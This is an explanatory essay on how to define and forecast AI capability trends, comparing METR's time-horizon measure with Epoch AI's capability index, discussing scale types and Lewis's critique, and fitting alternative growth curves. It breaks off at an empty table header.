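# Choosing the quantity to forecast in AI capability trends

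## What a capability forecast can be about

People who forecast AI capabilities mostly work from test results. They put the scores of past AI systems in order of date, look for a pattern, and extend it to systems that do not exist yet. Much of the data comes from two organisations: METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects results from many benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers.)

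People can use the same results to make quite different forecasts. One person wants to know how capable the best model will be in 2028, another how fast models are improving, and a third when they will pass some threshold. A forecast's target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exactly defined number, date or category that the forecast is about.

The choice of what to forecast can change the predicted date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two medians from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two targets sound similar. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AI timelines, since people who share a definition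 and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Five questions about one series

Suppose a testing group measures the time horizon of the best available AI model every four months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, here 50%. The invented results are 1 hour at month 0, 2 hours at month 4, 4 hours at month 8 and 8 hours at month 12.

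A forecaster might first ask for the level at month 18. The horizon doubles every four months, so it is 2^(t/4) hours at month t, or about 23 hours at month 18. To make this a definite target, the forecaster has to name the test, the success rate, the date and the rule for which models count. That rule is hard to set because the best model changes often. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index of model capability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. AI companies also keep stronger models that they have not released. Finally, the forecaster has to choose between the height of the fitted curve at month 18 and the measured horizon of the best model that month, which differ because real models scatter around the curve.

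The second question is about speed. The answer is a doubling time, such as 4 months, and it is meaningful only if the forecaster specifies the period and the models it covers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025 and 143 days for the 2024 models alone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which is much closer to the 143-day figure than to the 207-day one.

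A forecaster may instead want to predict a date, such as when the horizon will reach 40 hours, a working week. Solving 2^(t/4) = 40 gives t = 4 × log₂ 40, a little after month 21. Besides the threshold and the success rate, this forecast needs a rule for what counts as crossing the threshold. The crossing date could be the day the fitted curve passes 40 hours, the release date of the first model that can do it, or the day somebody publishes a measurement above 40. The gap between the last two can be long. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says a typical evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and it lists several prominent models with no horizon measurement. Kwa and colleagues forecast by naive extrapolation that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

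The level, the doubling time and the date are all read from the same trend line, so an error in one can cause an error in another. For example, a forecaster who correctly puts the doubling time at four months but believes the current horizon is twice its true value will forecast a date four months too early for every threshold.

A slope ratio is the speed of progress in a later period divided by the speed in an earlier one. If the invented series is split at month 6, each half contains one doubling in four months, so the ratio is 1. To define the ratio, the forecaster must state both periods and so choose a breakpoint, the date when the speed supposedly changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. For METR's time horizons, it cites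 a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The slope ratios are therefore 1.9 and 1.4, although both describe the same industry over roughly the same years.

Slope ratios have since entered company policy. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments, requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That baseline falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's breakpoint, when progress was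 already fast, so a ratio of 2 in METR's estimate means a much higher speed than a ratio of 2 in Epoch AI's. The choice of models also matters, and Mowshowitz grants that with public models only, one could argue that there was a single jump and the speed was otherwise unchanged.

The last target is a category, the progress type. In the invented series the logarithm of the horizon rises by the same amount every four months, so progress is classed as steady exponential. That classification depends on the list of categories, the period, the scale and the rule for choosing. The scale matters because in plain hours the increases are 1, 2 and 4, which would be classed as "accelerating". The rule matters when the data don't fit a trend exactly. If the model at month 16 had a horizon of 20 hours, where the trend predicts 16, two people with identical data could disagree about whether that was acceleration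 or noise if neither had written down beforehand how big a departure counts.

### Why a single benchmark makes a poor long-run target

The score on a well-known test would be simpler to forecast, but a percentage cannot go above 100. AI models now get close to that ceiling quickly, at which point researchers say the benchmark has saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, and Sarma and colleagues say that leading ones often do so within two years.

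Part of the reason is how people build the tests. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often select tasks that current models fail. Models therefore start near the bottom of the scale, and a small improvement in the models can then raise scores a lot.

Ho and colleagues use two examples to show that one test can miss even major differences between models when it is too hard or too easy for them. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding.

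The 100% ceiling on benchmark scores causes problems for all five targets. The level at a distant date is "nearly 100%" almost regardless of how fast AI improves. Measured speed drops toward zero as fewer unsolved questions remain, and progress on every benchmark is eventually classified as "slowing", whatever AI is doing. Even a date for reaching 99% is unreliable, because errors in a benchmark's own answers can keep the score below 100% permanently.

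Switching to a harder test doesn't repair the trend line, because scores on the two tests aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of much later AIs, because the benchmarks hard enough to challenge them haven't been written yet. A long-run forecast therefore needs a scale that spans many tests. METR and Epoch AI build such scales in different ways.

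### How METR computes a time horizon

METR compares tasks on a common scale: how long they take a person. Kwa and colleagues pooled three collections to get a wide range of difficulty: 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from HCAST that take a minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. One of the easiest tasks is a multiple-choice question about which file is a shell script, and one of the hardest is to make a financial backtesting program run 30 times faster.

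Skilled professionals then did timed attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded (for times of 1 hour and 4 hours, 2 hours). For 21 tasks without human runs, the researchers used estimates. AI agents, meaning models with software that lets them use tools, tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

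For each AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates β and h for each AI, where β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

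Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 2-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(1.2), or 77%. For a 32-hour task it is 23%. The curve passes 80% at about 1.6 hours, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. A reader could therefore misread a forecast of "an 8-hour horizon" by a factor of five if it doesn't state the success rate.

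Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the target more generally. They define p(t) as the chance that an AI solves a task drawn at random from all tasks of a certain kind that take humans time t. The q-time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals q. This definition works only if p(t) keeps falling as tasks get longer. It also makes explicit that a horizon depends on both the AI and the population of tasks.

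The length of task that an AI model can complete half the time depends heavily on which tasks are measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of its own work, estimates that the company's coding agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. On METR's tasks, the 50% point was already about 12 hours for a model from eight months earlier. Success rates also varied among OpenAI's tasks, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

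A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on METR's own software problems as the people who maintained the code. METR advises reading "2 hours" as the time a new hire or freelancer with little context would need. The AI itself usually takes much less time. A model with a 2-hour horizon can also have a success rate far from 50% on a particular 2-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

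Kwa and colleagues used release dates only in the last step, when they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The line's slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is nearly twelve doublings. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than the method. People still dispute what shape of curve to extrapolate.

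### How Epoch AI computes its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not use human time. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps make a common scale possible. If two models share one test, and one of them shares another test with a third model, a statistical fit can place all three on the same scale. This is close to an item response model, which examiners use to estimate test takers' ability and question difficulty together.

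The formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic curve as before. α is the benchmark's slope, which is high when its questions are about equally hard and low when their difficulty varies widely. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score σ(2 × (1.60 − 2.0)) = σ(−0.8), or 31%, and GPT-5 should score σ(1.3), or 79%. A much stronger model, with a capability of 4.4, should score 99.2%, and one 0.55 units weaker should score 97.6%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, but the benchmark is saturated at this level, so a year of progress adds less than two percentage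 points to the score.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if every C and D shifts by the same amount, or if every C and D doubles and every α halves. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It describes this scale as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that benchmark data support more than a ranking.

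Ho and colleagues used their scale to forecast both a speed, 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a level, about 4.4 units by October 2028. They also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's time horizon, because few people have a feel for 4.4 units. It puts the October 2028 level at 17 weeks of human work, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion tracked the measured horizons fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the forecast in weeks depends on two fitted lines instead of one.

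Nguyen and Fithian describe the tradeoff between the two measures well. METR ties capability to human time, which gives it a unit that anyone can picture. Epoch AI gives up that unit and in return can combine almost any benchmark that produces a score between 0 and 1.

### Where the two measures stand at the end of 2026

The time horizon has run into the problem it was meant to solve, which is that models become too capable for existing tasks to measure. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but warned that the latest models failed relatively few of them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval is so wide because METR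 needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection, leaving little to set an upper bound. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Other groups have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks, which the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating that set, so the estimate of its 50% horizon is imprecise, between 8 minutes and an hour.

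*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, dated 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It also adds open-ended work that no program can mark, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This gives forecasters reason to reconsider which tasks the target covers, because the horizon for automatically checkable software work may be very different from the horizon for research judgement.

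The ECI has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a percentage does, but it can keep rising only while people keep writing tests that the best models still partly fail. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one, so forecasters have to specify which they mean. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score. For a score in a single field, it also requires at least two results between 5% and 95%, because scores outside that range are too noisy.

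## Whether the scale supports statements about speed

In the last section's invented series, progress was steady on a logarithmic scale and accelerating in plain hours. Real data raise the same difficulty. The best ECI scores have risen roughly linearly, METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, and people use both plots to summarize AI progress. In his August 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that the two plots are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures AI capability. If he is right, "linear" and "exponential" may describe the chosen axis and give little information about how fast AI is improving.

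### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppose three runners start a race at 10:00 and finish at 12:00, 12:10 and 14:00. Their places, 1, 2 and 3, form an ordinal scale, which records their order but not the gaps between them. Consecutive places differ by one, even though the second runner finished 10 minutes after the first and the third finished 110 minutes after the second.

The clock times form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so we can say that the second gap, 110 minutes, was eleven times the first. Dividing one clock time by another makes no sense, because the zero (midnight) has nothing to do with the race. The same is true of Celsius temperatures. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

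The runners took 120, 130 and 240 minutes. These times have a true zero, so they form a ratio scale, and we can say that the last runner took twice as long as the winner.

Ordinal, interval and ratio scales differ in which renumberings they allow. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form y = mx + c, with m positive, which can move the zero and change the unit. A ratio scale allows only a change of unit.

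Three yearly capability readings of 1, 2 and 3 have a slope ratio of (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1, which means steady progress. If every reading x becomes mx + c, the ratio is still 1, because the c drops out and the m cancels. Squaring the readings gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps their order but changes the slope ratio to 5/3, so steady progress now looks like acceleration. A slope ratio therefore needs an interval scale. A doubling time needs a ratio scale, because adding 10 to the series 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which does not double.

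### Lewis's argument

Lewis starts from the point that questions about speed, acceleration and the size of a leap all compare gaps. Answering them for AI requires an interval scale of capability.

The next premise is that a test score reflects what the test measures, and that what the test measures reflects the capability people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking, since someone who scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. Comparing the sizes of gaps requires both links to be nearly exact. Sprint times measure running speed very well, but a footballer's ability does not rise in proportion to running speed, so nobody can use sprint times to work out how much better one footballer is than another.

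The argument depends most on the premise that no current measure of AI has links this tight. Lewis holds that each measure is related to capability by an unknown curve that preserves order but may distort everything else.

Benchmark percentages, the simplest case, are a ratio scale for the number of right answers but not for ability. A person who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than one who scores 4. The value of an extra point also depends on the job. An autopilot may be useless until it gets the last fraction of a percent right, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on a tiny share of its attempts could be transformative.

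Elo-type ratings, which chess players use, come from wins and losses. Each rating corresponds to a strength score with a true zero, and doubling a player's strength score doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. Such ratios are meaningful in chess because being good at chess is mostly a matter of winning, but most work is not a contest. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, which doesn't mean it is 1,000 times better at programming.

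The gaps between ECI values depend on the link function, the assumed curve that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a benchmark score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve implies that rising from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and rising from 50% to 88% takes two. With a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%, the second step would be only about 1.65 times the first. Ho and colleagues tried both curves on their data and found that they fit about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line.

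Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem, because it barely changes the broad picture. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The more serious worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, since people design tests to separate the models of the day. The fit can distinguish better models from changed tests only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the fit gives only the order of the models. Lewis suspects that the apparent speed-up of 2024 is partly an artefact of this kind.

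Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. In the ECI's formula, one extra unit of capability adds more to the log-odds of success on a benchmark with a steep slope than on one with a shallow slope. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) If all the benchmarks had the same slope, one unit would add the same amount on each, and the result would be a true interval scale. But Lewis points out that the scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and nobody knows what curve relates that to how well they do the work.

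Time horizons look safer, since hours have a true zero and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, but Lewis objects that the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Psychologists' models of response times have roughly this form, with differences in ability multiplying the time taken. A question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly might take an outsider weeks with the textbooks, yet few would say that their abilities differ by several orders of magnitude. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability than the horizon is, and AI progress measured by that logarithm is roughly linear.

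Another criticism is that the exponential is an artifact of METR's statistics. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, suggests that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The post recovers the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks the model solved. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied with a refit that used a different curve and still gave exponential growth. The employee attributed the exponential to two facts: the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly constant rate. The growth in hours is therefore a real finding about these tasks. It doesn't answer Lewis, who accepts the finding and asks whether the steady rise in scores or the exponential rise in hours better represents capability.

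### The same models on both axes

The conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between their scale and METR's makes the disagreement easy to see:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on their original scale, and the horizon comes out in minutes. For OpenAI's o3, which has a capability of 2.51, the formula gives 108 minutes, very close to the 110 that METR measured. Applied to four other models from their list, it gives:

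| Model | Capability (C) | Converted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The three steps are 0.37, 0.31 and 0.37 in capability units, and 11, 31 and 135 in minutes. The same steps therefore look nearly even in capability units but explosive in minutes.

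The formula also converts speeds. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so each year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03), or about 7.6. The −4.58 cancels because it affects both years equally. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 2.03 = 0.34 years, a little over 4 months. Ho and colleagues give about 4 months in a footnote but about 5 in their main text. The formula gives 5 months at the bottom of their interval for the yearly gain (0.45 units) and 3.4 months at the top (0.67 units).

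A constant gain in C and a constant doubling time are thus the same claim in different units, as a commenter on Lewis's essay also insists. The conversion makes the logarithm of the horizon a linear function of C, so if it were exact, slope ratios would be the same on both scales. Epoch AI reports different ratios, 1.9 for its index and 1.4 for METR's horizons. The two figures use different breakpoints and different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap, but the relation between the scales may also not be quite linear.

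Epoch AI regards equal gains on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as equally impressive. It also says that changes in the index's slope indicate faster or slower progress, but that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. At launch, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

People's impressions are hard to use as a standard, however. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose perhaps twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many users found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual, or that their estimates for early models are poor because data are sparse. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of the gaps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was never any reason to expect them to match what people find impressive.

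### The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis's hardest case for the time horizon compares two consecutive versions of one Anthropic model. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the update from 4.5 to 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept.

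If capability is m times the horizon plus c, the update is 426m and the distance from a horizon of zero to Opus 4.5 is 293m, so moving the zero or changing the unit does not change their ratio.

The 719-minute estimate is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that it falls to 431 minutes if only the private tasks are counted, and that other reasonable curves lower it by up to 35%, to about 467. With Opus 4.5 held at 293, either figure would make the update smaller than all earlier progress. Lewis notes that at an 80% success rate, the update was about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

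The argument doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in all the time before them. Anyone who treats hours as units of capability therefore has to say, at every date on the curve, that capability grew more in the previous seven months than in the entire history of computing before them.

The update is much easier to believe if progress is counted in doublings. The step from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the roughly 13 between GPT-2's 2 seconds and Opus 4.5. METR's staff seem comfortable with this reading. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, one of them argues that a complex task naturally breaks down into several simpler ones, as getting groceries breaks down into driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity contains several tasks of the level below,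 time grows exponentially with the level. The same person sees no reason why a model with twice the horizon should feel twice as good, and would not be surprised if it sped up long tasks by only a factor of 1.2.

I think that this is the right reply to the hard case, but it gives up a lot.

Someone who measures capability by counting doublings is claiming that it grows steadily rather than exponentially. That claim holds only if every doubling is an equally large step in capability.

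### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, α is the AI's ability, and the curve f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The slope β and the curve f are the same for all the AIs. The curve is a spline, meaning smooth pieces joined end to end, and the only condition on its shape is that it never falls. In a fuller version of the model, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, and related tasks can have correlated difficulties.

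The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have nearly the same chance of success on a task of any given length.

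Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where nearly four doublings add only one unit in total. If an AI developer's models gain one unit every four months, their horizon would rise from 2 to 30 minutes in four months, an apparent doubling time of about one month. The next doubling, to an hour, would take another four months. A forecaster would report a sharp slowdown even though the models had improved at a constant rate.

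The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted each model with some families of tasks left out and then predicted the results on those families. Both of their versions did better than the straight-line method on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these AIs' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, though, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The analysis also takes the human times as given, but 29% of the tasks lacked usable timings, so their times are expert estimates.

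Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's exponential trend. When they plotted the abilities (α) instead of the horizons, a simple rescaling matched METR's published values almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The straight-line method still recovers ability well because the flat stretch is short and each ability estimate draws on all the tasks. They conclude that METR's plot may be tracking ability more closely than it tracks time horizons. If so, the trend in ability is sound, but the labels in minutes are misleading for some models.

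This is weaker support for long-range forecasts. METR's tasks stop at about 30 human hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Evidence is also thin at the top of the present range, since only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's enlarged collection have measured human times. Models could move from week-long to month-long tasks very quickly if difficulty is flat over that range, or take years if it rises steeply.

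Lewis's deeper objection applies here as well. The flat stretch is flat in log-odds of success on METR's tasks, and we don't know how that scale relates to capability in general either. Nguyen and Fithian do establish that equal steps in human time are not always equal steps in log-odds, though both are reasonable scales for the same data.

### What forecasters can still claim

Defenders of the time horizon can point out that measuring in human time gives it a meaning outside the tests. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Epoch AI's team agrees that METR's measure has this advantage, in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but considers the ECI better for tracking the general pace of progress. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that human expert time is the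 most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive.

Using faster or slower people as the anchor would change the task times. But if they were faster by about the same factor on every task, all the horizons would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

Although the scale is anchored to human time, METR (2026) says in a January note on the measure's limits that twice the horizon does not mean twice the automation. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Human time also works much better as an anchor in some fields than in others. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price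 should roughly follow the hours of work.

Forecasters can avoid much of the dispute by predicting the measured quantity itself. "The 50% horizon on METR's tasks will pass 167 hours by 2030" is a claim about hours, and its truth doesn't depend on how much capability an hour represents. A slope ratio for the ECI is equally well defined, provided nobody presents it as the speed-up of AI in general. METR says the most important numbers in its original work were of this kind, namely the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend would reach one month of work.

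Lewis accepts such forecasts but finds them a little too convenient. People care about a one-month horizon because they expect it to change how work gets done, but a forecast of the horizon alone leaves that expectation unexamined until the date arrives. The objection seems fair, but it applies to what people infer from the forecast, and the forecast can still be right.

Renumbering a scale in a way that preserves order doesn't change claims about order or the dates on which models crossed a threshold. If the horizon passed 40 hours on 1 June, its logarithm passed log 40 on the same day. A predicted crossing is less secure, because it depends on the scale on which the forecaster draws a straight line. In the last section's invented series, the exponential trend reaches 40 hours a little after month 21, while extending the latest gain of one hour a month gives month 44. New data can show which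 forecast was better. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons much better than a straight line in hours.

Even the order of two models could be wrong if their horizons are similar. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This can hardly affect a comparison between models as far apart as GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

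Some readers think Lewis asks too much of a scale. One commenter on the essay notes that temperature scales also involve conventions, and that a single degree matters far more to an engineer near absolute zero than at room temperature. Lewis replies that physicists justified their scale by repeatedly checking theory against measurement. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give slightly different readings, but the measures of AI produce curves with different basic shapes. Lewis accepts that people can roughly compare large gaps, so capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. Such comparisons rule out absurd scales, but they are far too imprecise to distinguish a slope ratio of 1.4 from one of 1.9.

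Lewis prefers economic measures, with reservations, because a dollar is at least a real unit of what people will pay. Another commenter on the essay agrees that revenue is a good number and adds that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. A dollar scale has a true zero and equal steps, so the problem with that forecast comes entirely from extrapolating the trend.

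## Forecasting with a fitted curve

A trajectory is a curve of capability against time, fitted to past models and extended forward. The right curve would give the level at every date, the speed in every period and the crossing date for every threshold. But a forecaster first has to choose a family of curves, and several families usually fit the past about equally well.

### The main families of curves

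Let H be the time horizon, y its logarithm to base 2, and t the time since some starting date. Exponential growth is a straight line in the logarithm:

y = a + bt

The horizon doubles every 1/b units of time, for ever. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, and the simplest curve of that kind adds a squared term with a positive c:

y = a + bt + ct²

A more extreme version is the hyperbola H = A/(T − t), which reaches infinity on date T. A power law in the logarithm covers several cases at once:

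y = a + bt^k

Growth is exponential if k = 1, faster if k is above 1, and slower if k is below 1, so a forecaster who uses this family doesn't have to decide in advance which kind of growth to expect.

An S-curve levels off:

H = L × σ(r(t − m))

L is the ceiling, r sets the steepness, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the horizon gains the most hours per month. At that date, H is half of L.

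Long before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later barely changes the early curve, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its horizons, since small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

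The invented series from the first section, which went from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, shows how quickly forecasts from different families of curves diverge. The table compares the exponential with a quadratic (y = 0.19t + 0.005t², t in months) and an S-curve with a ceiling of 40 hours, all of which pass through the first and last measurements.

| Month | Exponential | Quadratic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
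| 4 | 2 hours | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 23 | 33 | 18 |
| 24 | 64 | 174 | 28 |
| 36 | 512 | 10,200 | 38 |

During the first year, both alternatives stay within about 11% of the exponential. Real horizons are far too noisy for a difference that small to show. Two years later, the highest forecast is more than 250 times the lowest.

A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a curve has the right shape. METR's straight line through the logarithms of its original horizons has an R² of 0.98. But if the true curve were the quadratic in the table, a straight line through the logarithms of its four values would still have an R² above 0.99.

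### Moss's four curves

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured how much the choice of curve family matters for METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. METR first estimates the horizons and then fits a line through them, whereas Moss estimated everything together in one item response model. In this model, a task's difficulty rises linearly, on average, with the logarithm of the time humans need, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An AI's ability is a trend that depends on its release date, plus its own deviation from that trend.

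Moss then tried linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends for ability. Because difficulty is linear in log time, a linear trend in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. The saturating trend is an S-curve in ability, so it puts a ceiling on the horizon.

To compare them, Moss used a leave-one-out score. The usual procedure hides one result, predicts it from all the others, takes the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and adds up these logarithms over all the results. The four totals were within about 6 points of each other, and Moss treats this as a tie. The forecasts were nowhere near a tie. These are the dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals:

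| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
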